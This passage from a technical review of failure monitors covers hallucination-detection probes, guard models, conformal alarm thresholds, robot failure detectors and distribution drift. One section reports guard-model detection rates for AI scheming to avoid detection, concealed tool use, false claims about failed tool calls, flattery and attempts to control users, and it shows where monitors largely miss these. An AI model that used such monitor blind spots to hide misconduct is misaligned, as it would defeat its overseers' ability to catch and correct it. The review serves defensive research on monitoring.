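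The probe did not detect wrong answers as well as sampling did. It also has the same weakness as semantic entropy, because a question that gets ten identical wrong answers is labeled "low" in its training data.

In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) train an uncertainty head to judge each claim in a text separately. The head is a network of about 10 million parameters that runs beside a frozen language model. It reads the model's *attention weights*, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. GPT-4o split the training texts into claims and labelled each one as supported, unsupported or too general to check. Labelling the answers to 3,300 biography questions cost about $100.

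On biographies written by a 7-billion-parameter model, the head had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the best untrained score and the 0.29 expected from a random score. Heads that read activations instead of attention weights did worse, apparently because they soon memorised details of the training topics.

### Flagging invented names as the text appears

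In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) look for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. Entities occupy specific tokens, so a monitor can flag them immediately, whereas a claim may not be clear until the end of a sentence.

To label the training texts, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as invented. They trained a linear probe that gives every token a score from 0 to 1. A phrase such as "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its final digits, so training gradually shifts its emphasis from all the tokens in an entity to the highest-scoring one. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

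A stronger version also trains adapters, small additions to the primary model's weights. The adapters can change what the primary model writes, so the researchers recommend penalizing changes to its output during training. With a suitable penalty, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote about as well as before, and the AUROC was 0.890, almost the same as with their usual training.

The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. The untrained scores are semantic entropy and two measures based on token probabilities.

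| Test | AUROC, best untrained score | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, probe with adapters | Detection rate with adapters, at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes' advantage is greatest on long answers. On short answers, an untrained score can be just as good. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the entropy of the token probabilities detected wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe.

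Even the monitor with the best results on long answers would raise many false alarms. If a text contains 100 entities, 10 of them invented, a monitor with a detection rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would flag about 7 of the invented entities and 9 of the real ones.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probes to stop an answer as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% without the monitor and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping doubtful answers raised this accuracy, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical.

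Some false statements contain no invented entity, such as "Einstein was born in Vienna", which wrongly links a real person to a real city. The method did not target these errors, but the probes may detect some of them because Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase.

### New topics, longer answers and other models

A learned module may depend on peculiarities of its training questions. For example, it might learn that a model is usually wrong about medicine, which would not help with questions about law. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simplified version of Kadavath and colleagues' head, and it did worse when the training and test questions came from different collections. In Kadavath and colleagues' own experiments, the estimates also carried over only partly to new tasks, where they were poorly calibrated.

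Probes that predict semantic entropy seem to carry over to new tasks better than probes that predict correctness. When Kossen and colleagues tested both kinds on familiar tasks, the average difference in AUROC was less than 3 percentage points in either direction. On new tasks, the semantic entropy probes were ahead by 2.2 to 10.5 points. The size of this lead is hard to interpret because the paper describes the test inconsistently. According to the text, they trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the others, but according to a chart caption, they trained them on every dataset except the one tested. A probe trained on a single dataset would more easily learn that dataset's peculiarities.

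Shelmanov and colleagues trained their head on biographies and tested it on seven other topics. The table includes the AUPR of a random detector, which equals the share of false claims.

| Topic | Random score | Best untrained score | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
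| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The head's AUPR falls from 0.66 on biographies to 0.34 on landmarks, but much of this drop may come from the smaller share of false claims about landmarks. The head beats the best untrained score by 0.10 to 0.23 on the new topics and by 0.16 on biographies, so most of what it learned seems to carry over. Adding other topics to the training data improved the results by at most 0.02. A head trained for another model on English biographies also beat the untrained scores on biographies in Russian, Chinese and German. All these texts contain encyclopedia-style facts about well-known people and things, so the tests do not show how well the head would work on other kinds of text, such as legal advice.

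Obeso and colleagues' medical test is a larger change of topic, and their probes did as well on it as on the long factual answers. The length of the training answers mattered more than the topic. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of the specialised probes when tested on short answers, but those trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, however many examples they had. The second result is unfortunate because short answers are much easier to label. It also limits what earlier studies can show about chatbots, since the "long" answers in Kossen and colleagues' tests average only about 100 characters.

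Probes also worked on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models and used it to check the other models' answers, which requires running the text through the probe's own model. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. Probes on larger models did better, and text from larger models was harder to check.

This agrees with Ashuach and colleagues' finding that another model's activations usually predict a model's errors as well as the model's own activations do. Much of what such probes detect is therefore probably shared across models rather than private to one. The probes may be detecting facts obscure enough for most models to get wrong. This is useful for monitoring because engineers can attach a probe to an open model and use it to check text from a closed one.

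Each module's developers ran these tests themselves, on models with at most 70 billion parameters. The results give some reason to expect a probe to work on a new topic, but they do not replace testing it on labelled examples of that topic.

### Labels and length in the test scores

All these scores depend on deciding which answers are wrong, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels against those of a person who independently searched the web, and the two agreed on 84% of 50 entities. They also inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as invented.

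Labels this noisy limit how well any honest detector can score. Suppose a test has 500 invented and 500 real entities. With the error rates from the Wikipedia check, the labels would mark 403 of the invented entities and 79 of the real ones as invented. A detector that was always right would then appear to catch 403 of 482 invented entities (84%) and to raise false alarms on 97 of 518 real ones (19%). Its AUROC would be

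(1 + 0.84 − 0.19) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.82

If only 10% of the entities were invented, the figure would be 0.67, yet the probes with adapters reached about 0.90. Claude's labels may be more accurate on ordinary model output than on the edited passages. Or the probes may have learned to predict some of Claude's mistakes, which is easy when the same method labels both the training and the test data. For example, counting entities with too little information as invented could let a probe score well by flagging real but obscure names.

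Shelmanov and colleagues also used GPT-4o to label both their training and test claims. A better test would train the module on automatic labels but score it against careful human labels, like those Farquhar and colleagues used for their 150 biographical claims.

Automatic labels can also favour short answers. For brief answers, Farquhar and colleagues measured word overlap with a reference answer using the F1 score, and counted an answer as right if the score was above 0.5. Suppose the reference is "Portugal" and the model writes "Fado is the national music of Portugal". Ignoring "the", one of the six words matches, so F1 is

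2 × (1/6 × 1) ÷ (1/6 + 1) = 0.29

The correct sentence would be labelled wrong. Such labels would make any doubt score that rises with length seem better at detecting errors than it is. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem for sentence-length answers by having GPT-4 judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference, and they checked its judgements against human ones.

Doubt scores also depend on the length of the text. Farquhar and colleagues average the logarithms of token probabilities because this works in practice, but they acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification. Taking the highest score in a text favors higher scores for longer texts, which have more chances to contain a stray high score. If one token in 1,000 has such a score, 18% of texts with 200 tokens will contain at least one, as will 63% of texts with 1,000 tokens.

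Obeso and colleagues score mathematical solutions in this way. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, part of the AUROC of 0.88 could come from length alone. They compare the probes with four other scores, but none is the number of tokens. Comparing the probes with token count, or comparing right and wrong solutions of similar length, would show how much length contributes.

Results for the same method also vary with how researchers adapt it. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 in its developers' tests on single sentences, but 0.60 to 0.71 in Obeso and colleagues' tests on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Long answers are harder, but Obeso and colleagues also had to adapt the method to long text because it was designed for single statements. Their adaptation may explain some of the probes' lead over semantic entropy.

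### Unsafe output of unfamiliar kinds

Language models can also produce unsafe text, such as instructions for a crime or a false report that a task succeeded. Developers detect it with *guard models*, which read a conversation and estimate the probability that it is unsafe. Commercial guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because developers train them on vast collections of known ones.

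In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. They then used a language model to check samples of the training data for the missing kinds. It usually found matches in fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of these were false matches. The researchers also checked that simple properties such as length could not identify the test conversations.

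They set each threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations triggered an alarm. They also tested whether two detectors of unusual input would help. One uses the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's activations in the guard model and those of safe training conversations. The other uses *perplexity*, which measures how improbable the tokens are, on average, according to a language model trained on safe conversations. The monitor adds a multiple of the unusualness score to the guard model's score. The researchers chose the largest multiple that did not reduce detection of familiar failures, and they used no unfamiliar failures to choose it.

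The table gives detection rates for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters.

| Kind of unsafe output | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Harmful answers to prompts designed to defeat safety training | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about missing tools or failed tool calls | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
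| Concealed use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The guard model's detection rate fell from 90.8% on familiar failures to an average of 31.3% on unfamiliar ones. Feng and colleagues report 38.8% because their averages include the familiar failures. Adding both detectors raised the average on unfamiliar failures to 39.2%, but almost all of this gain came from kinds of failure that the guard model could already partly detect. The average rose from 54% to 68% on the four kinds unrelated to tools or code, but stayed at about 1% on the other three, the same rate as an alarm that went off at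 random on 1% of conversations.

Perplexity is a weak signal for false claims about tools because only a few tokens in such conversations are unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them. An ensemble of five guard models did not help either, because the five gave very similar scores. Its average detection rate on unfamiliar failures was 29.5%, slightly lower than a single guard model's.

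The combined monitor raises many false alarms on unusual but harmless conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone raised no false alarms, but adding both detectors raised the false-alarm rate to 97.8%. If 5% of safe conversations were as unfamiliar as these and the rest had the intended false-alarm rate of 1%, the overall rate would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 97.8% = 5.8%.

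Perplexity alone caused far fewer false alarms on the Swahili conversations (10.9%) and provided more than half of the improvement in detection. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data reduced its false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6% without changing average detection. This solution needs little data, but developers first have to find and check each harmless kind of unfamiliar conversation.

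Feng and colleagues claim that adding unusual-input detection to a small guard model helps more than using a guard model 20 times larger. This is true for one of the two model families they tested. A Qwen guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors detected an average of 29.9% of unfamiliar failures, against 28.5% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. For Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model with both detectors reached 27.4%, while the 27-billion-parameter guard model alone reached 32.9%.

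Guard models can also be trained on more kinds of failure. The researchers trained guard models on six of the seven unfamiliar kinds and tested them on the seventh. To check whether any benefit came from variety, rather than from one of the six resembling the seventh, they compared the results with the combined alarms of six guard models, each trained on only one of the six kinds. Training on all six together worked much better for concealed tool use and scheming, but made little difference for most of the other kinds.

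## Turning a score into an alarm in time to act

A threshold gives the intended false-alarm rate only on cases like those used to set it, as Feng and colleagues' test on Swahili conversations showed. For robots, an alarm must also come while there is still time to prevent the failure.

### Three ways to set a threshold

Engineers who know what misses and false alarms cost can set the threshold from those costs, as in Chow's rule. Suppose a missed failure costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, and the doubt score is a calibrated probability of failure p. An alarm is worthwhile if 20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21, about 4.8%. This assumes that every alarm prevents the failure. If responding prevents only 30% of failures, the condition becomes 6p > 1 − p, and the threshold rises to about 14%.

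Another way is to choose the highest acceptable error rate among accepted cases, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did in 2017, then find the threshold that accepts the most cases without exceeding it. The error rate in a sample can be low by luck, so the engineers need a margin. Suppose the limit is 2% and a threshold accepts 1,000 labelled cases. If at most 12 of them are errors, the engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. If they try ten thresholds on the same cases and keep the best, one may pass by luck. Dividing the 5% risk of a mistake equally among the ten lowers the maximum for 1,000 accepted cases from 12 errors to 9.

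Both methods need labelled failures. Conformal calibration needs only successes, because it sets the threshold from a target false-alarm rate.

### Conformal calibration

Suppose engineers have doubt scores from 99 successful robot runs and want at most 5% of successful runs to trigger an alarm. They sort the scores and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. In general, for n scores and a target α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.95 = 95.

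The reason is that if the next successful run comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a 5 in 100 chance. This argument works for any doubt score, however badly calibrated, but it requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. A 5% target also requires at least 19 successful runs. With 18, even the largest score is too low a threshold, because the next run has a 1 in 19 chance (5.3%) of exceeding it.

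The exact promise is that a future successful run has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, averaged over all such runs and over all the sets of 99 that the engineers might have collected. It leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- The rate for one particular calibration set can be higher. In nine out of ten sets of 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate is between about 2% and 9%. With 999 runs, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.
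- The rate can be much higher for some kinds of case. If 80% of successful runs are easy tasks with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 20% are hard tasks with a rate of 21%, the overall rate is still 5%.
- The promise does not cover the detection rate. A random number used as the doubt score would also give 5% false alarms, and it would catch only 5% of failures.

### A threshold for a whole run

A robot's *policy* is the model that chooses its movements. A monitor scores the policy many times during a run, and a successful run counts as a false alarm if the score crosses the threshold even once. Setting a separate threshold for each moment, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, therefore produces too many false alarms. With 20 independent moments, 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of successful runs would trigger at least one. Real scores are similar from one moment to the next, which lowers this figure, but it usually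 stays above 5%.

The usual solution is a *functional conformal band*, which treats each run as a single case:

1. Use some of the successful runs to find the average score and its typical spread at each moment.
2. For each remaining successful run, find the largest number of spreads by which its score ever rises above the average.
3. Apply the conformal rule to these numbers, one per run, to get a multiplier q.
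4. At each moment, set the threshold to the average plus q times the spread.

Suppose q is 2. While the arm moves through empty space, the average score is 0.10 and the spread is 0.02, so the threshold is 0.14. During a grasp, the average is 0.30 and the spread is 0.10, so the threshold is 0.50. A score of 0.20 would trigger an alarm in empty space but not during the grasp.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared separate thresholds with the band on ten simulated household tasks. For a policy called OpenVLA, separate thresholds raised the alarm on average 15% of the way through a failed run, compared with 45% for the band, counting a missed failure as 100%. But their *balanced accuracy* was only 0.62, compared with 0.74 for the band. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, and random guessing would score 0.5.

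In step 3, Liu and colleagues use an ordinary percentile instead of the conformal rank, so they claim no guarantee for small samples. For two of their real-robot tasks, they had only 20 successful runs for calibration. Building a band would leave about 14 of these for step 3, fewer than the 19 needed for a 5% guarantee.

Combining alarms also weakens the guarantee on false alarms. If a monitor has two scores, each with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and either can trigger the alarm, the combined rate can be as high as 10%. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, each score had a target false-alarm rate of 15%. On 75 successful runs, one score raised 13 false alarms and the other 14, and 21 runs (28%) had a false alarm from at least one score.

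### A detector that reads the policy's activations

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It can attempt tasks it was not trained on, so engineers cannot collect failures for every task in advance. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained one failure detector on several tasks and tested it on others.

The detector reads the activations in the policy's last layer. Its training data include successful and failed runs, each with one label, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. One version gives each step a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores. Another uses a small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. Each check takes less than a millisecond with either version.

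In the real-robot test, an arm attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures per task and kept three tasks out of training. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five different choices of the three held-out tasks.

| Doubt score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, adding up step scores | 0.87 | 0.64 |
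| SAFE, recurrent network | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Distance to activations from stored runs | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Highest entropy of the policy's output tokens | 0.59 | 0.54 |

On new real-world tasks, the best version of SAFE is only moderately better than chance, and its lead over the distance score is smaller than the amount results vary with the choice of tasks. SAFE did better in simulation, with an average AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks, against 0.74 for the best alternative. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

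The threshold also had problems with new tasks. Gu and colleagues calibrated it on familiar tasks, and on three of their five benchmarks it raised more false alarms on new tasks than the target allowed. The conformal guarantee no longer applies because successful runs of a new task come from a different distribution than the calibration runs.

In one simulated test, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the score probably reflected a difficult task or starting position. An alarm this early is enough for declining a task, but it doesn't identify a mistake that the robot could correct.

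### Detectors trained only on successes

Many robots learn by imitating human demonstrations, which are nearly all successful. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested detectors that need no failed runs. The best one uses a network trained to turn observations from successful runs into random noise that follows a bell curve. An unfamiliar observation tends to land unusually far from the curve's centre, and the doubt score is the square of that distance.

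Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. These averages use whichever score did best in each test, so an engineer who had to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy. Each test on the real robot had only 50 runs.

These detectors flag anything unfamiliar as a failure, so changed conditions can cause false alarms. Xu and colleagues started some runs with a crumpled towel and a spatula beside it, and others with a towel of a new colour. With thresholds calibrated under normal conditions, most of the detectors flagged too many runs, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but engineers can do this only after the robot has succeeded in those conditions. The problem was smaller in simulation, where thresholds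 from normal runs still worked after a camera moved by 10 cm.

Xu and colleagues point out that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, and suggest that these should perhaps count as failures. This is reasonable if jerky movement could damage something, but if the only aim is to fold the towel, the flags are false alarms.

### Predicting the result of the next movement

A camera image can look normal just before a bad movement. Liu and colleagues' monitor, ReAP, therefore has two parts. A detector estimates risk from the current images. A predictor uses the same images and the policy's next planned movements to estimate what the detector's internal representation of the scene will be after those movements. It then scores that representation in the same way. Either part can trigger an alarm. For most policies, the predictor predicts 10 steps ahead.

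Both parts learn from successful and failed runs. The target is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. The rising target is only approximate, because a robot may do everything right until it drops the object at the end.

Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on a real two-armed robot, running each of three tasks 40 times. The first three columns give balanced accuracy, and the last gives the time per check, including the 67 milliseconds the policy takes.

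| Monitor | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 0.713 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 81 ms |
| SAFE, adding up step scores | 0.688 | 0.892 | 0.681 | 67 ms |
| Xu and colleagues' noise score | 0.650 | 0.893 | 0.632 | 77 ms |
| FIPER, unfamiliar images plus disagreement among sampled movements | 0.513 | 0.759 | 0.800 | 225 ms |
| STAC, disagreement between successive plans | 0.613 | 0.721 | 0.546 | 224 ms |

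ReAP's detector takes only 10 ms and can check new images while the policy is still computing. FIPER and STAC are slow because they sample 32 sets of movements for every check.

The samples are too small to rank the monitors reliably. The robot failed at stacking plates a quarter of the time, so 40 runs would include about ten failures, and catching one more would raise balanced accuracy by 0.05. The lead of 0.008 over SAFE on that task is therefore weak evidence of a better monitor.

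The comparison with SAFE also depends on the training target. Liu and colleagues trained SAFE with their own rising target instead of its original right-or-wrong labels. In a simulated test with OpenVLA, this moved SAFE's average alarm from 93% of the way through a failed run to 64%, but lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.797 to 0.687. ReAP's balanced accuracy on the same test was 0.770. ReAP warns earlier than the original SAFE but isn't clearly more accurate.

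On new tasks, ReAP's balanced accuracy in simulation fell to 0.677, compared with 0.653 for SAFE. The thresholds were calibrated on successful runs of the new tasks, which a robot would not have on its first attempt. The real-robot experiment only recorded alarms, so it does not show whether acting on them would have prevented any failures.

### How the length of a run inflates scores

Simulators often end a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues until the time limit. A monitor that only counts steps can then separate failures from successes perfectly, although the count is useless as an early warning. To avoid this, Gu and colleagues scored every run of a task only up to the length of that task's shortest run.

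In *RESCUE* (2026), Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues measured the effect. All 262 failures in their data lasted the full 220 steps, while the typical success took about 100. Counting steps gave an AUROC of 1.000. A more sensible score, the time since the arm last moved by more than a centimetre, had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs but only 0.637 over an early part of each run, so most of its apparent performance came from the length of the run.

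### Replaying a run from the middle

RESCUE is a method for testing whether an alarm leads to a better result. It works in a simulator, where researchers can return to any moment of a run and try something else:

1. Run the policy normally and save the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps.
2. Return to a saved state and either let the policy continue or carry out a scripted recovery. In the script, the arm freezes, puts down and releases anything it seems to be holding, and backs away before the policy takes over again.
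3. Repeat this four times with slightly different random disturbances to the arm, or 16 times if the result is close.
4. Call the state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate is at least 50%. With 16 attempts, this takes about 10 successes.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, in 1,562 runs and replayed those runs 128,340 times from saved states. Each replay had only the time that remained in the original run.

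In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, 66 of 481 runs failed. In only 14 of those failures did letting the policy continue work reliably from at least one saved state. The scripted recovery did so in 33, and at least one of the two responses did so in 34. In the other 32 failures, neither response worked reliably from any saved state, so even a perfectly timed alarm would not have made either response reliable.

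The script didn't always help. For π0.5, each response made 25 of 55 failures recoverable. For deliberately weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the script lowered the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51 in one test and from 51 to 41 out of 87 in another.

The chance to recover usually ended early. In OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, the last recoverable state typically came at step 44 if the policy continued and at step 64 with the script. The monitor that measured time since progress raised its alarms at step 133 on average. When the policy continued, every monitor was too late in more than half of the recoverable failures it caught.

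Alarms at random moments were also too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, so late alarms alone don't prove that the monitors were badly timed. When recovery is possible only near the start, almost any alarm is likely to come too late. A useful monitor would have to do clearly better than random timing, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' version of SAFE did not.

### When stopping costs more than it saves

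The researchers calculated the value of stopping and starting again from the records of the runs, without replaying that option. They counted each reset as a loss of 1 unit and the time for a typical successful run as a loss of 0.1. A run that fails needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time, while stopping a run that would have succeeded adds a reset and a new attempt.

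With the time-since-progress monitor on OpenVLA-OFT, stopping a failing run at step 133 instead of step 220 saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets. A false alarm adds 1 reset and a new attempt equivalent to 0.30 resets, but saves 0.06 by cutting the original run short, for a net loss of 1.24 resets. One false alarm cancels the savings from about 14 detected failures. Successful runs are also much more common than failures, so the monitor must raise very few false alarms to produce a net saving.

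| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Detection rate | 88% | 52% |
| False-alarm rate at which stopping breaks even | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate, with a 5% target | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Break-even rate for a detector that catches every failure at once | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |

Even a perfect failure detector would not be worth using at the common target of 5%. Without a monitor, each completed OpenVLA-OFT task takes 0.297 resets, and the real monitor added 0.084. A rule that stopped every run still going at step 168 added only 0.004 and needed no sensors.

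The version of SAFE did worse, although it ranked failures well. Its threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but the rate on held-out tasks averaged 26.5% over three training runs. It added about 0.5 resets per task. A monitor that compared several sampled movements from π0.5 had a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and still added an estimated 0.02 resets per task.

A monitor can score well on ordinary tests without clearly reducing costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues checked 15 combinations of monitor and test set against five common measures of detection and timing. The monitors passed 61 of the 75 checks, but none of the 15 combinations was clearly cheaper than having no monitor. Choosing thresholds to minimise cost didn't help much, since in five of eight settings the resulting threshold was so high that the monitor never raised an alarm on the test runs.

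These results depend heavily on the assumption that a failure only wastes time. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and every correct alarm prevented it, the same formula would put the break-even false-alarm rate for OpenVLA-OFT at about 11% instead of 1%, and the monitor with a rate of 7.25% would become worth using. Monitoring is also more useful when failures are frequent. On a weakened model that failed in 34% of runs, the version of SAFE slightly reduced the time lost. The simulation involved no real damage, so it provides little evidence about a robot that might break a glass or hurt someone.

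The cost model also shows why it can be better to let a run continue after a correct alarm. Suppose a run has a 40% chance of success and would last another 80 steps, equivalent to 0.08 resets. Continuing has an expected cost of 0.08 + 0.6 × 1.30 = 0.86, while stopping costs 1.30. Continuing is therefore better, even though the run is more likely to fail than succeed. Stopping becomes better only when the chance of success falls below about 6%.

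### Choosing a response

The best threshold therefore depends on the response, and so does the harm from a false alarm.

| Response | Result of a false alarm | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | Someone does the task again | Another way to get an answer |
| Stop | The robot starts again | A safe state to stop in |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Delay, or a spoiled run | A controller that can handle the current situation |
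| Pass the case to another model | Extra computation | A model that makes different mistakes |
| Call a person | An interruption | Someone available, with enough time to understand the problem |

A model can withhold its answer in tasks like reading brain scans, because the radiologist can then use the ordinary procedure. A robot holding a pot of hot water doesn't have that option, because doing nothing is also an action. Stopping works for a robot arm over a table, but not for a drone in the air.

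RESCUE's scripted recovery is a very simple backup controller. Using it instead of stopping and resetting cut the monitors' added cost by a factor of 3 to 13, because a false alarm then usually causes a short delay instead of a new attempt. But in the main tests, no monitor clearly reduced the cost with either response. A more capable recovery method might, but the researchers make no claim about that.

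Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also mention AEGIS, a method that passes control to a stronger policy when needed. The stronger policy may succeed where a script would not, but it has to start from the state the first policy left.

A person can deal with the widest range of problems but needs the most time. To measure how much warning ReAP gives, Liu and colleagues had a language model mark roughly when each simulated failure began. Among the failures ReAP caught, its alarms came before that moment by an average of 8% of the run's length for OpenVLA and 4.5% for another policy. The failed runs lasted 535 frames, so the warnings were about 43 and 24 frames, which would be 2.2 and 1.2 seconds at 20 frames per second. An automatic stop could use that time, but someone looking after several robots would have to notice the alarm, find the right robot and work out what was wrong, which could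 easily take longer. SAFE's alarms came slightly after the failure had begun. None of these experiments tested whether a person could step in successfully.

Frequent alarms make this harder. Suppose one operator supervises ten robots that each make 30 runs an hour, and failures and alarms occur at the rates measured for π0.5 with the time-since-progress monitor. The operator would get about 37 alarms an hour, 19 of them false, and about 16 more failures would trigger no alarm. An operator who finds nothing wrong half the time may start to respond slowly or ignore alarms, as security analysts with alert fatigue do. The detection rate measured in a test would then overstate the share of failures the operator prevents.

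The system can reduce the operator's workload by responding to each alarm with a simple automatic action, such as pausing or backing away, and calling the operator only if the score stays high. This suits failures that develop slowly, such as repeated attempts to grasp an object. It is riskier for sudden failures, because the automatic action uses up time in which a person could have helped.

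## Falling performance across a stream of cases

Most of the monitors described so far judge one output or one run at a time. A hospital also needs to know whether its model has begun to make more mistakes than it used to, which it can tell only from many cases. If a model's error rate rises from 2% to 4%, the new errors may look just like the old ones. But if the hospital has the correct answers to 1,000 cases, it can detect the change, because it will find about 40 errors when the old rate would have produced 20, give or take about 4.

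Correct answers often arrive late or never, so engineers might count alarms instead of errors. On 10,000 cases, the monitor in the first section's worked example raises 650 alarms when the model's error rate is 2% and 800 when it is 4%. But it also raises about 800 if the error rate stays at 2% and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6.5%, perhaps because a new scanner produces grainier images. Engineers therefore cannot tell from the number of alarms alone whether the model has become less accurate or the inputs have changed harmlessly.

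### Three kinds of drift

- *Covariate shift*, which leaves the correct answer for each input the same, can also be a new mix of ordinary inputs, as when a clinic starts to see older patients.
- In *label shift*, the class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before. During an epidemic more patients have flu, with the usual symptoms.
- In *concept drift*, the relation between input and correct answer changes.

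Concept drift can lower a model's accuracy without changing anything a monitor measures. Suppose the model that predicts whether a bone needs a cast reads 1,000 scans with a confidence of 0.95 on each. It answers "cast" on 200 scans and is right on 190, and it answers "no cast" on 800 and is right on 760. Then, under a new guideline, half of the patients who would have had a cast get a removable splint instead. The same scans still produce the same answers with the same confidence, but only 95 of the "cast" answers and 780 of the "no cast" answers are now right, so accuracy falls from 95% to 87.5%.

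An input feature can also change completely without affecting accuracy if the model ignores it. The cause of a shift matters because engineers can repair a broken data pipeline but not a change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reproduces both sources of change on labelled data to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved both estimates.

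### Why no label-free method works under every shift

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that no method can estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data without an assumption about the shift. This holds even with complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs. The assumption must uniquely determine how answers depend on inputs in the new data, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier for that data.

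They illustrate this with two bell curves, but a simpler example works too. A classifier reports pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. In the labelled data, 450 of 500 ill patients and 100 of 500 healthy ones have a shadow, so the classifier misses 50 ill patients and wrongly reports pneumonia in 100 healthy ones, a total of 150 errors in 1,000 cases. Later, only 270 of 1,000 new patients have a shadow.

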